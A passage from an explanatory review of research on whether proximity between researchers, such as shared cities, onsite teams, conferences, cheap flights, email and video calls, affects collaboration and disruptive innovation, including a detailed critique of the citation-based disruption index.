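Moretti has one other piece of evidence, and none of Wiebe's ten criticisms is specifically about it. At its peak in 1996, Kodak employed more than half of the inventors in Rochester, New York. Digital photography then destroyed the market for film, and by 2007 the city's cluster had shrunk by 49.2% relative to other cities. Moretti followed Rochester inventors who worked neither for Kodak nor in photography. Their productivity fell by about 19% relative to that of inventors elsewhere, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 30%.

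The invention of digital cameras had nothing to do with Rochester, so Kodak's decline is a better natural experiment than ordinary moves between cities. But it covers only one city, and the decline may also have hurt Kodak's suppliers, local investors and the university. Any of these effects could have reduced patenting even if inventors never learned anything from their neighbours.

Newer work suggests the question is still open. Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, report that local inventors produce more patents when top inventors move to their area. They use state taxes to separate the newcomers' effect from other causes of local growth. The approach is promising because taxes influence where top inventors live, but it is valid only if taxes did not affect local patenting in any other way.

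### What happens when professors move?

Professors who change university gain new colleagues nearby, often better ones. In *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, Yan and Ni track 11,535 American professors who moved between 2011 and 2020 and more than 200,000 who stayed. About 35% of the moves were to universities in a higher prestige tier and 20% to universities in a lower one.

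The movers' output changed very little. Yan and Ni projected each professor's earlier trend forward and compared it with what happened after the move. On average, the professors published about 3% more papers than projected, and the gap never exceeded about 5%. Even those who moved to more prestigious universities had no sustained gain. Citations, adjusted for field, were about 11% below the projection four years after the move. The clearest change was the small rise in new collaborators.

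These projections may understate the benefit. Suppose a professor publishes two, three and four papers in the three years before she moves. Extending that trend in a straight line gives eight papers in the third year after the move. If she levels off at six, the analysis counts this as a shortfall, although she might have stayed at four without the move.

Other comparisons give mixed results. When Yan and Ni compared movers with professors who had not moved, movers published 1.2 to 1.8 more papers per year after moving than before, but their output had already been rising. When they matched 6,837 movers with similar professors in the same discipline and at the same rank, the difference in output was almost zero. Full professors seem to have published 4% to 5% fewer papers after moving, while their citations rose by 25% to 35% within five years. They may have chosen to write fewer, better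 papers, but this result comes from one of many subgroups.

The professors were also established researchers who could take their projects and coauthors with them. The study leaves out students and postdocs, who seem to gain most from the people around them.

### Why do the answers differ?

Some of the disagreement comes from mistaking an effect on people for an effect on a place. In *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger studied chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields compared with the fields of other German chemists. The émigrés raised it by drawing new researchers into those fields, rather than by making existing researchers more productive.

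This fits with Waldinger's finding that scientists in Germany did not publish less after losing their colleagues. Suppose ten researchers in a city each write three papers a year, and a famous scientist's arrival attracts five more who write at the same rate. Excluding the famous scientist's own papers, the city's output rises from 30 papers a year to 45, although nobody has become more productive. The field gains those 15 papers if the five came from other fields, but gains none if they were already doing the same work in another city.

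A funder who wants to enlarge a field should therefore ask where the people in a new hub came from, since the number of papers they write there doesn't show this.

Average output can also stay the same while output shifts from senior to junior researchers. If a mentor writes one fewer paper so that a student can write one more, a study of the whole group will find no change, while a study of professors alone will find a loss. The group may still be better off ten years later, when the student is running a lab. Few studies of output last long enough to measure this, and the professors in the faculty study had already finished their training when it began.

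## Do remote teams produce fewer disruptive ideas?

Citation counts don't show whether a paper opened a new line of research or helped many people continue an old one. Meeting in person may matter more for papers that open new lines. The main evidence is *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023), which compared onsite and remote teams using 20 million papers and 4 million patents. It measured originality with a disruption score, which critics say penalises papers for having long reference lists.

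### How the disruption score works

The score depends on how later authors cite a work. If they cite it and ignore the works it built on, it has probably replaced them. If they cite it together with those works, it has probably added to them. The formula is:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the work and at least one of its references. R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the work. D is 1 if every later paper is counted in F, and −1 if every later paper is counted in B.

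Suppose 30 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 10 cite both, and 60 cite only the references. The paper's disruption score is (30 − 10) / (30 + 10 + 60), or 0.2. Now suppose the same paper had a longer reference list. Ten of the 30 also cite one of the added references, so 20 papers now cite only the paper and 20 cite both. Another 100 papers cite the added references but not the paper, which brings that group to 160. The same discovery now scores (20 − 20) / (20 + 20 + 160), or 0.

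Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96. The 2001 paper reporting the human genome sequence scores −0.017, which puts it in the bottom 6%. A low score means that a paper built on earlier work, not that it was bad, and few biologists would consider the genome paper a failure.

The genome paper's rank also shows how tightly scores bunch around zero. The average score was 0.003 in a sample that Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) drew from the same database for *Disrupting Science*. Lin, Frey and Wu usually count a work as disruptive if its score is above zero, which only requires F to be larger than B. A paper that 11 later authors cite alone and 10 cite with its references passes this test. More than a quarter of onsite papers pass it, so "breakthrough" is too strong a word for what the study counts.

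### How large is the gap?

The papers date from 1960 to 2020, during which the average distance between coauthors grew from about 100 kilometres to nearly 1,000. Lin, Frey and Wu count a team as onsite if its members are in the same city, so a team from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, both in Pittsburgh, has a distance of 0 kilometres. About 68% of the papers came from onsite teams.

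The share of papers with a score above zero fell from 28% for onsite teams to 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents, it fell from 67% to 55%.

These teams differ in more than distance. Remote teams are larger, they have become more common over time, and their members are further into their careers. Larger teams, recent papers and older authors all tend to have lower scores wherever people work. Lin, Frey and Wu therefore adjusted for these differences one after another. The table shows how far remote teams fell below onsite teams at each step, in percentage points:

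| Adjusted for | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Team size | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Also whether the work dates from after 2000 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Also field | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Also lasting differences between authors | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Also career age, mix of disciplines and weak ties | 0.9 | 0.8 |

With all the adjustments, more than four-fifths of the gap for papers disappears. The predicted share of papers scoring above zero still falls from 20.4% to 19.5%, or about nine fewer papers in every thousand. This difference is highly statistically significant, but with over 13 million papers even a trivial difference would be.

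For patents, most of the gap disappears when the analysis compares each inventor's remote patents with the same inventor's on-site patents. Inventors who work in remote teams seem to produce less disruptive patents in any team. Lin, Frey and Wu suggest a similar pattern in science, where less disruptive scholars may end up at marginal universities and have more to gain from distant partners.

Another weakness of the patent data is that they list inventors' home addresses. Two engineers who share an office but live in different suburbs can therefore count as a remote team. This may be common, since 75% of the patent teams count as remote, and in 70% of those the members live an average of 200 kilometres or less apart.

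Even the adjusted gap for papers may partly reflect selection, because researchers choose which projects to do with whom. A chemist might pursue her boldest ideas with colleagues down the hall and run measurements for a group abroad that needs her instrument. Her onsite papers would score higher, but moving the foreign group to her city would not make its project bolder.

The study might also understate the value of proximity, because it counts everyone in the same city as onsite. If only sharing a room or a building matters, this hides much of the effect. A funder therefore can't use the study to decide whether to lease an office in a city where the researchers already live.

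Lin, Frey and Wu nevertheless advise managers to give projects aimed at disruptive innovation to onsite teams. They also want governments to make housing affordable where knowledge industries cluster. A gap of 0.9 points is weak support for either recommendation.

By contrast, papers and patents by more distant teams received more citations in their first five years. Freeman and colleagues similarly found that papers by teams spread across several American cities had more citations in most of the years they studied. A funder who judged the same papers by citations would prefer remote teams, at least before any adjustments.

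### Who comes up with the idea?

Lin, Frey and Wu argue that early ideas are hard to put into words, so people develop them best in person. Once a project has taken shape, its members can write down what needs doing and divide it up at a distance. If this is right, the same scientist should do different work in a remote team than in an in-person one.

To test this, they collected 89,575 statements in which authors reported who had done what on papers published in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE* between 2003 and 2020. About two-thirds of the papers were in *PLOS ONE*. They then looked at 21,373 scientists who had worked in both onsite and remote teams. These scientists helped to conceive the research 63% of the time in onsite teams and 51% in remote ones.

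Scientists on remote teams were also less likely to help with writing, with the share falling from 60% to 49%, while the share helping with experiments barely changed, from 42% to 43%. But the share helping to analyse data fell from 58% to 50%, which doesn't fit the theory well, because Lin, Frey and Wu class analysis as a technical task that should suit remote work. These drops are partly explained by remote teams being larger, so that each member does less. Each additional member lowered a scientist's chance of helping to conceive the research by 3.6 points. Adjusting for team size, field and period reduced the drop in conceiving from 12 points to 5.4.

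The study also followed 15,294 pairs of scientists who had worked together both onsite and remotely. These pairs conceived research together 33.5% of the time when they were in the same city and 28.3% when they were apart. After adjustment, the difference shrank to 2 percentage points.

The gap between onsite and remote teams was larger when junior authors worked with senior ones. In onsite teams, two authors had about a 34% chance of conceiving the research together, whether their citation counts were similar or very different. In remote teams, the chance was 33% for authors with similar counts but 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. Lin, Frey and Wu conclude that onsite teams give new researchers a better chance to help shape ideas.

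But many junior authors in onsite teams are probably students of the senior author, as Lin, Frey and Wu acknowledge. Students and their advisers are supposed to plan research together. A junior author in another city may be someone else's student who joined to run one part of the work. The gap could therefore be due more to the advising relationship than to distance.

These figures also measure who took part in conceiving the research, not how good the idea was. If three people plan a project in one city and then recruit two specialists elsewhere, the specialists lower the remote team's average, even though the three would have had the same idea without them. A laboratory experiment that Lin, Frey and Wu cite avoids this problem and found that virtual communication curbed idea generation.

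### What happens when a team splits up?

Chen and colleagues came closer to answering the question a funder would ask, because they followed the same teams before and after their members separated. Carl Benedikt Frey co-wrote both studies, and both use the Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of papers and citations, but almost all their definitions differ.

*Disrupting Science* counts a team as distributed if at least one member belongs to a different institution. The team from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon would therefore be distributed under this definition, but onsite in the other study. The paper also uses a much higher cutoff for disruption, counting a team as disruptive in a given year if its average score is in the top 10% of the whole sample.

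The sample covers nearly 13 million teams from 1961 to 2020. A team is an exact set of authors, so a group that gains or loses a member counts as a new team. The effect of splitting across institutions can be measured only in the 13% of teams that published in more than one year. More than 70% of the teams that changed their arrangement went from one institution to several, for example because a member took a job elsewhere.

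When Chen and colleagues compared different teams, distributed teams were 2 percentage points less likely to be disruptive than teams in one institution, whose rate was about 11%. When they compared each team with itself over time, the difference fell to 0.6 points, or about 6% of the usual rate. Lin, Frey and Wu found an adjusted relative gap of about 4% for papers, so in both studies the average disadvantage of distributed teams over the past 60 years was small.

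The effect may have grown with time. A separate analysis of the years around the split found that, four years afterwards, teams were more than 2 points less likely to be disruptive. But few teams last that long, and teams that stay together tend to become less disruptive anyway, perhaps because their later papers develop their first idea. Adjusting for how long a team had been publishing barely changed the main result.

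Chen and colleagues also estimated the effect separately for each period. Distributed teams were less disruptive before 1990, in the 1990s and in the 2000s. For 2010 to 2020, the estimate was slightly positive but not statistically significant. It was positive and significant only for the years after 2015. So the evidence that the disadvantage disappeared in the 2010s is stronger than the evidence that it reversed.

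Lin, Frey and Wu split their data only at 2000. With full adjustments, the penalty for papers was 1.3 points up to 2000 and 0.8 points afterwards. The penalty for patents showed no such decline. This split would hide any reversal that began in the 2010s, because it averages that decade with the one before.

The explanation that Chen and colleagues favour is better technology. Zoom, Slack and Google Drive all appeared in the early 2010s, and many teams had relied on email before that. To test this, they compared teams according to how many broadband subscriptions per person there were in the countries where the members worked. The estimated effect of being distributed, in percentage points, was:

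effect = −1.0 + 1.6 × (broadband subscriptions per person)

The penalty is about 0.7 points at the sample's average of 0.17 subscriptions and almost zero at the highest value in the data, 0.62. Broadband could therefore explain why the penalty disappeared, but not why distributed teams did better after 2015. The link with broadband was also significant only at the 10% level. Outside science, Song (2026) reports in *Remote Work* that companies that adopted remote work released more major updates to their mobile apps with no loss of novelty.

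Distributed teams may also have done better because their members gained new colleagues. After 2010, teams that split did an estimated 2.8 points better if the move raised the average ranking of their universities. There was no such benefit before 2010. Chen and colleagues think that researchers who move to a better university pick up ideas there, and that modern tools let them share those ideas with their old team. But researchers who have just been hired by a better university may have been about to do their best work anyway.

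The apparent reversal could also arise because the score changes over time. Papers from after 2015 had at most about five years to collect citations. The analysis compares teams in the same field and year, but that doesn't fully correct for the short period if some kinds of team collect citations faster than others. Distant teams do receive more citations in the first five years, and research on team size suggests that short periods can make the wrong teams look disruptive. The result for 2015 to 2020 should therefore be recalculated now that the papers are older.

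Both studies also rely on the affiliations printed on the paper, which may not show where the team had the idea. Chen and colleagues mention Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, who met while sharing a photocopier and whose 2005 paper helped make mRNA vaccines possible. If one of them had changed universities just before the paper came out, both studies could have counted the paper as remote work. Errors like this probably make the measured penalty smaller than the real one.

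### Do long reference lists lower the score?

The score became well known through research on team size. In a study first posted as *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans found that small teams had higher scores than large ones. Wu later co-wrote the study of remote teams, which used the same score.

*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) argues that the link between larger teams and lower disruption is largely an artefact. Huang and Xie were puzzled that papers behind Nobel Prizes had 6.5 authors on average, compared with 2.2 for other papers from the same decade and broad field. In 47 million publications, they confirmed that the usual disruption score falls as teams grow, but found that it also falls steeply as reference lists get longer. The average score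 drops below zero at about 11 references, reaches its lowest point at about 30 and then stays close to zero.

Larger teams generally cite more references, which lowers their disruption scores, but the pattern is uneven. In the 1990s, single-author papers averaged 28.0 references, four-author papers averaged 24.0, and papers with ten or more authors averaged 27.9. However, single-author papers are more likely to have very short reference lists, and papers with very short lists have the highest scores.

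To show that the drop is partly mechanical, Huang and Xie shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number each paper made and received almost the same. No paper in the shuffled network could really have displaced another, but the score still fell as reference lists grew longer. The fall was about 85% as large as in the real data.

They then randomly removed references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those in single-author papers, and recalculated the scores. The small-team advantage reversed, whether they counted citations over 2, 5, 10, 20 or 30 years or without a time limit.

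This correction may go too far. Suppose a team's paper has 30 references and the procedure deletes 20 of them. A later paper that cites the team's paper and one of the deleted works now seems to cite the team's paper alone, which raises the team's disruption score. A single author's paper that had only ten references to begin with gets no such increase, because only the larger teams had references deleted. Huang and Xie warn that the exercise is a diagnosis of the measure and doesn't show what causes disruption.

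Their second correction avoids the problem by comparing the paper with one reference at a time and averaging the results:

1D = average over all references r of (Fᵣ − Bᵣ) / (Fᵣ + Bᵣ + Rᵣ)

Fᵣ, Bᵣ and Rᵣ are the same three counts as before, but for reference r alone. Suppose a paper has two references and 40 later papers cite it. Ten of those also cite the first reference, and none cite the second. Another 60 papers cite only the first reference, and 60 others cite only the second. The score is (30 − 10) / 100, or 0.2, for the first reference and (40 − 0) / 100, or 0.4, for the second, so the new score is their average, 0.3. The usual score would be (30 − 10) / (30 + 10 + 120), or 0.125, because it treats the two references as one.

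With the new score, larger teams are again more disruptive, in all four broad areas of science and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. Huang and Xie also checked both scores against 1,469 papers that experts had recognized, for example with a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award. The new score ranked a recognized paper above an ordinary one 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the award. The old score did so 73% of the time for Nobel papers but only 26% of the time for the papers behind *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year, well below the 50% expected by chance.

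That result is impressive, but it may partly reflect the papers' fame. If far more people cite a paper than cite its references, Fᵣ will usually be large and the new score will be high. Prize-winning papers have many citations, so a plain citation count might also pick them out. Huang and Xie checked that the number of references could not pick them out, but they don't report the same check for the number of citations.

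### What do defenders of the score say?

In 2024, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli argued in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the growing length of reference lists distorts the score. After they adjusted for this, the trend in disruption between 1995 and 2015 was no larger than noise, and larger teams scored slightly higher than small ones. The defenders' published replies were to earlier critics.

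Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen and his coauthors had counted citations for only five years. Small teams' papers often take longer to attract attention, so a short period favours large teams. Lin, Li and Wu repeated the analysis with the same adjustments for reference lists, citations and year. They also found that larger teams scored higher at five years, but smaller teams scored higher at ten years or more. They found the same reversal when they scored the same 676,831 papers from 2005 over five years and then over twenty.

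This doesn't answer Huang and Xie, who found an advantage for large teams even over 30 years. One group corrected for long reference lists by equalising them, and the other by adjusting for their length in a regression. The regression also compared papers with similar numbers of citations, which removes part of what large teams achieve if their papers are cited more because they contain more important discoveries.

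Another reply to the comparison with shuffled citations comes from Park, Leahey and Funk (2025). *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* defends their finding that science as a whole has become less disruptive. Their critics had also compared average scores in real and shuffled networks. Park and colleagues object that shuffling leaves R almost unchanged, so the two averages are bound to follow similar paths. When they dropped R from the formula, the score still fell over time in the real network but stayed flat in the shuffled one.

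Dropping R removes only one of the two ways a long reference list lowers the score. In the example with 30, 10 and 60 papers, the score without R is (30 − 10) / (30 + 10), or 0.5. With the longer list, it falls to (20 − 20) / (20 + 20), or 0, because 10 of the papers that seemed to cite only the work also cite at least one of the added references.

The two sides also disagree about the data. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and the paper gets the highest possible score as soon as anyone cites it. The critics checked 100 papers that their database, SciSciNet, listed as having no references and found that 93 of them did have references. Park and colleagues replied that the critics should have used cleaner data, since SciSciNet included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several books by Dr. Seuss.

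This reply raises a problem for the research on distance, because both studies of remote teams used the Microsoft Academic Graph, from which SciSciNet was derived. However, those studies excluded many doubtful items by requiring at least two authors with known institutions. The average score of 0.003 in *Disrupting Science* also suggests that very few papers with missing references entered its sample.

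The defenders' broadest argument is that many other measures give similar results. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) lists 105 studies of whether disruption has changed over time. Most report a decline, including some that analyse the text of patents, the features of cars or recordings of Brazilian music instead of citations. The decline is therefore less likely to be purely an artefact of reference lists. But even if the score is reliable for comparing science across time, it could be biased for comparing remote teams with onsite ones.

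### Does the distance result survive a corrected score?

Nobody seems to have repeated the study by Lin, Frey and Wu with Huang and Xie's new score or with equalised reference lists. Lin, Frey and Wu adjusted for team size, which removes some of the problem, but not for the number of references. If remote teams cite more works than onsite teams of the same size, part of the remaining 0.9-point gap comes from how the disruption score is calculated.

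Not all of the criticism applies to their result, though. Their main measure is the share of papers that score above zero, which depends only on whether F is larger than B. R can shrink a score towards zero but can't change its sign. In the shuffled network, the average score fell because of R but stayed above zero. The 85% figure therefore doesn't show that reference lists bias the share of papers above zero.

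The other mechanism does apply. Adding a reference to a paper's reference list can move later papers from F to B but never from B to F, so a longer list can only lower the paper's chance of scoring above zero. The size of this effect depends on how much the reference lists of onsite and remote teams differ.

The closest thing to a corrected test is *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (Yu, Rahwan and Jia, 2025), which used a disruption score without R and placed teams on a six-step scale of distance, from the same department to different countries. More distant teams had slightly lower scores, and the number of references accounted for about 15% of that link. After adjustment for references, team size and several other factors, a one-standard-deviation increase in distance was associated with a score 0.023 standard deviations lower. In a second database, the figure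 was 0.015.

So the link with distance probably doesn't come entirely from the number of references, but it is tiny. The adjustment may have missed some of the bias, because it assumed that each extra reference lowers the score by the same amount, while Huang and Xie found that the first 30 references cause most of the drop.

Yu and colleagues focused mainly on whether the works a paper cites also cite each other. Papers whose references had few such links scored higher on disruption, and onsite teams wrote more of them. This accounted for about 45% of the association between distance and disruption. People who work near each other may be better at combining ideas that nobody has connected before. But if a paper's references cover separate topics, later authors may also have less reason to cite the paper and its references together, which would raise its score regardless of what it contributed.

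Repeating the distance study with Huang and Xie's score would help but might not settle the question. If citations raise that score, it will favour remote teams, whose papers are cited more. A convincing test would compare onsite and remote papers with similar reference lists and report the results with and without an adjustment for citations.

Lin, Frey and Wu also compared how often teams introduced a new scientific concept, a measure that doesn't depend on references and so avoids the objections to the disruption score. Onsite teams did so in 0.40% of their papers and remote teams in 0.32%, so remote teams were about a fifth less likely to. For patents that introduced a new technology code, the figures were 3.33% and 3.22%. But these appear to be raw comparisons, and adjusting for team size, period and authors removed most of the gap in the main analysis.

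A small penalty could also be worth accepting if remote work makes more projects possible. Taken at face value, the adjusted figures would mean that 100 remote papers include 19.5 with a score above zero, compared with 20.4 for 100 onsite papers. A funder who supported only onsite teams would gain about one disruptive paper per hundred if every project still went ahead. But some researchers can't move, and their best partner may live in another city. If the onsite requirement prevented five of the 100 projects, the remaining 95 would include about 19.4 disruptive papers, slightly fewer than the 19.5 from remote teams.

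## Can visits, conferences and video calls replace a shared workplace?

Researchers who can't move to the same city can still spend a week together at a conference, visit each other a few times a year or talk by video. That is more likely to be enough if people need contact mainly to find each other than if they need it throughout a project. Labs separated by the Jussieu moves showed no clear drop in joint papers, but they were still on the same campus.

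### What survives when a colleague leaves

Inventors who change city move much further than that. In *Gone but not forgotten*, Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006) studied who cited the patents inventors produced after moving. They estimated that about 50% more knowledge flowed back to an inventor's old city than if the inventor had never lived there. According to Clancy, the comparison is with people who work on similar technology in other cities equally far from the inventor's new home.

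Suppose an inventor who leaves Ames, Iowa, for New York would normally receive 100 citations from a city like Ames. On these figures she receives 150 from Ames. Clancy reports that 80% of the extra citations came from people who had shared a patent or an employer with the inventor before the move. In this example, that means 40 of the extra 50 come from those people and only ten from everyone else in Ames. Living in the same city seems to leave few lasting links between people who never worked together or for the same organisation.

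People in the inventor's old city who worked on the same technology cited her about 35% more than people elsewhere did, while those who worked on other technologies cited her about 75% more. This makes sense if she would have come across the first group anyway, through patents and conferences, but met the second only because they were nearby. Some of the extra citations may not reflect continuing contact, though. If an inventor begins a project in Ames and finishes it in New York, her old colleagues have good reason to cite the resulting patent even if they never speak to her again.

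Links between companies persist in a similar way. Rosenkopf and Corredoira (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, found that semiconductor firms became more likely to cite another firm's patents after losing employees to it.

### Mathematicians who know each other

In mathematics, personal ties explain about half of the effect of distance on citations. Head, Li and Minondo (2019), in *Geography, Ties, and Knowledge Flows*, analysed 29,404 citations between papers whose authors' careers they could trace. They recorded 14 kinds of tie, such as having written a paper together, worked at the same university or had the same PhD adviser. They compared the papers that cited a given article with papers from the same field and year that did not.

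Between different universities, their estimates amount to:

ties ignored: odds of citation ∝ distance^(−0.068)

ties counted: odds of citation ∝ distance^(−0.037)

The odds that one mathematician cites another are 27% lower if their universities are 1,000 kilometres apart instead of 10. After accounting for ties between the two mathematicians, the odds are only 16% lower. The rest of the apparent effect of distance arises because mathematicians tend to know people who live near them. About 30% of mathematicians work at the university where they took their doctorate.

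The effect of distance also shrank over time. Once the researchers accounted for ties, it was no longer statistically significant after 2004. Between mathematicians who both worked in the United States, it was not significant at any point from 1990 onwards. The effect of ties grew, with one additional tie raising the odds of citation by 72% around 1990 and by 94% around 2007, although by then anyone could search for papers online.

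In this study, being at the same university had a large effect on citations between mathematicians over the whole period from 1980 to 2009, separate from the effect of distance. For every 100 citations between current colleagues, the main estimates imply about 64 between former colleagues who now work 1,000 kilometres apart, and about 44 between similar mathematicians at that distance who never worked together. Former colleagues therefore keep a good part of the advantage, but not all of it. Clancy concludes from the study that a mathematician's move to another department has little effect on whether former colleagues cite each other. That goes too far, because the result for recent years concerns how far apart two universities are, not whether two people work at the same one.

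Some of the apparent effect of ties on citation comes from shared interests, because mathematicians choose advisers and coauthors who work on the same problems. On average, a tie was associated with 80% higher odds of citation, but the figure fell to 46% when Head and colleagues compared papers within much narrower subjects.

### The conference that a hurricane cancelled

Lasting ties are useful to a funder only if people can form them without moving, and conferences are the most common way to try. In August 2012, the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before the start because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The programme was already public, so we know who would have attended.

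In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018) used the cancellation as a natural experiment. They collected the names of 17,467 academics from the 2009 to 2012 programmes of this meeting and a similar one, the Midwest Political Science Association's. They checked whether each participant later wrote a paper with another participant, ignoring people who had already presented a paper together at the meeting.

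The cancellation lowered a participant's chance of doing so by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16% (95% confidence interval roughly 0.7 to 4.1 points). The drop was clear only for partners at other institutions. Colleagues at the same university could talk on campus, so they relied less on the event.

The political scientists whose meeting was cancelled did not publish noticeably fewer papers overall. They seem to have written slightly fewer papers with other participants and slightly more with people who were not on the programme, though neither change was statistically significant. So the cancellation may have changed whom they worked with more than how much they published. The meeting might also have helped them find better partners, since the papers they wrote with other participants appeared in journals ranked five places lower, on average, than joint papers by people whose conference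 took place.

A rough comparison suggests that a shared building produces more collaboration per person than a conference, but that a conference produces far more for each day people spend together. A simple version of the researchers' calculation gives a loss of 76 collaborating pairs among the 4,203 people on the conference programme, or one pair for every 55 people. In the earlier example of 20 teams in one building, the Jussieu estimate implied about three extra pairs of collaborating teams a year. If each team has three members, that is one pair for every 20 researchers. The comparison is rough because the conference figure counts pairs of people over about two years, while the building figure counts pairs of labs in a single year.

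Conferences also spread knowledge among people who don't go on to collaborate. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, Leite Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2020) used the same cancellation to estimate that presenting a paper at the meeting raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points.

Head and colleagues found something similar at the Joint Mathematics Meetings, a large annual conference in the United States. Two mathematicians who had attended in the same year were no more likely than others to cite each other. But if one of them had presented a particular paper there, the other's odds of citing that paper were 8.3 times as high. This is not a natural experiment, and people may go to a conference because its programme includes work they already need. Citations are also so rare that the chance of one remains small even after this increase.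 In the study's wider sample, about 9 in every 100,000 possible citations took place, and multiplying that rate by 8.3 gives about 75 in 100,000.

### A week at a small conference

It is hard to get to know people at a meeting of 4,000. The Gordon Research Conferences are much smaller, with 80 to 150 scientists spending a week together at a remote site. They run one session at a time and leave afternoons free for conversation. *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (Chai and Freeman, 2019) followed 1,254 attendees of 15 of these conferences in biology, held between 1992 and 1995. It compared each attendee with one or two scientists who worked on similar topics and had a similar publication record but did not attend.

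People who apply to a conference may already be looking for collaborators. To reduce this selection problem, Chai and Freeman used predicted attendance instead of actual attendance. They based the prediction on how far away a scientist worked, how long the scientist had been publishing, and how closely the scientist resembled a typical attendee.

By this method, collaboration with other attendees rose by 19.5% among scientists who had worked with one of them before, and by 9.4% among those who had not. Chai and Freeman could calculate a percentage rise for the second group, who started with no such collaborations, because they added one to every count before taking logarithms. For someone who would otherwise have had no joint papers with attendees, the 9.4% means about 0.09 joint papers a year.

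This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the hurricane. When Chai and Freeman analysed all the scientists together, they found a statistically insignificant decrease of 1.8%, which is odd if both groups gained. Their method also works only if distance, experience and similarity affect collaboration solely by changing who attends. But scientists with similar interests have more reason to work together wherever they meet. Chai and Freeman also found that junior attendees formed 64% more collaborations with other attendees than senior attendees did. If experience affects collaboration directly, it can't be used to isolate the effect of attending.

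Junior scientists start with fewer contacts, and a week of posters and meals lets senior people discover them. But attendees who had already worked with more of the others later formed many more collaborations, so a small conference partly serves to keep old partnerships going.

### Cheaper flights

Conferences let people meet once, but a joint project may need several visits. Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé (2020), in *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?*, tested whether the price of travel holds collaboration back. They compared collaboration between pairs of US universities before and after Southwest Airlines, a low-cost carrier, expanded to fly between airports within 50 miles of each university. They used a directory of more than 20,000 chemists and related scientists to identify who worked at which university from 1991 to 2013.

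Collaboration rose by 30% to 110% after Southwest Airlines arrived. NBER's *More Affordable Travel Alters Chemistry of Collaborations* (2018), a summary of an earlier version of the study, put the increase at about 50%. Good scientists with weaker colleagues at their own institutions gained most, but women did not seem to benefit. The projects became more novel on average, and more of them combined skills from different subfields or relied on specialised equipment.

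Airlines don't choose routes at random. If Southwest expanded into cities whose universities were already growing, cheap flights could get credit for collaborations that would have happened anyway. Catalini and colleagues ran several checks for this kind of error and regard the result as causal. If they are right, airfares kept some chemists from working together even when they all had email. A travel budget might then achieve some of what a funder wants from a shared building, especially for strong researchers who work far from others in their field.

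The study doesn't show at which stage of a project the visits mattered. A cheap flight makes it easier to give a talk at another university and meet a future partner there, or to spend two days finishing an experiment with an existing partner.

### When email arrived

Email made it easier to work at a distance without anyone having to travel. BITNET, an early academic network, let researchers exchange messages and data files. In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006) studied 270 American universities, of which only three had joined BITNET by 1981 and 225 had by 1990. They used 16,495 papers from seven electrical engineering journals to compare pairs of universities before and after both had joined.

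Once both universities in a pair were on BITNET, collaboration between them rose by 40% to 50%, depending on the estimate. The journals did not publish more papers over the period, so the increase reflects a shift from work within one university to work across several, and doesn't show that BITNET led to more research.

Email helped pairs of one top-ranked and one middle-ranked university more than other pairs, and among these, the largest gains went to universities close to each other. If email were a substitute for meeting in person, distant pairs should have gained the most, since they had the most travel to save. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that email is more useful to people who can also meet. For example, a professor at a leading university might plan an experiment over lunch with someone across town, then email them the data for analysis.

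Universities chose when to join BITNET, and some may have joined because their researchers were starting to work with outsiders. But *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022), a later study of the same network, points in a similar direction. It found that inventors with links to a university patented substantially more after the university adopted BITNET. The increase came from new teams of inventors, so email did more than help existing teams work faster, although the members of a new team may have known each other for years.

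### Video calls

Video calls let people see and hear each other, which email does not. In *Virtual Communication Curbs Creative Idea Generation* (2022), the laboratory experiment that Lin, Frey and Wu cite, Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav tested how well video replaces a conversation in person. They put 602 people into pairs and randomly assigned each pair to talk in the same room or by video. The pairs had five minutes to think of creative uses for an everyday product and one minute to choose their best idea.

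Pairs on video came up with about 15 ideas on average, compared with about 17 for pairs in the same room, but they were at least as good at choosing among their ideas. The researchers then ran a similar experiment with 1,490 engineers in five countries at a telecommunications company. Engineers on video again came up with fewer ideas but were no worse at choosing among them.

People on video looked more at their partner and less around the room. Brucks and Levav argue that this narrows their attention, which makes it harder to think of unexpected ideas but no harder to compare options. If so, a team could meet in person to decide what to work on and use video for most of the later work.

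A research project, however, is very different from a five-minute exercise. A pair who have two fewer ideas in one call can talk again the next day, and scientists often think of ideas alone. The experiment also began with two people already in conversation, so it did not test whether they would have found each other.

### Finding partners, doing the work and passing on know-how

The cancelled conference and the 90-minute sessions at Harvard suggest that short meetings help most with finding collaborators. Video calls are much less useful for this, because people usually have to arrange them and rarely do so with someone they have never heard of. The organiser of an online event could pair up strangers, but none of these studies compares an online conference with one in person.

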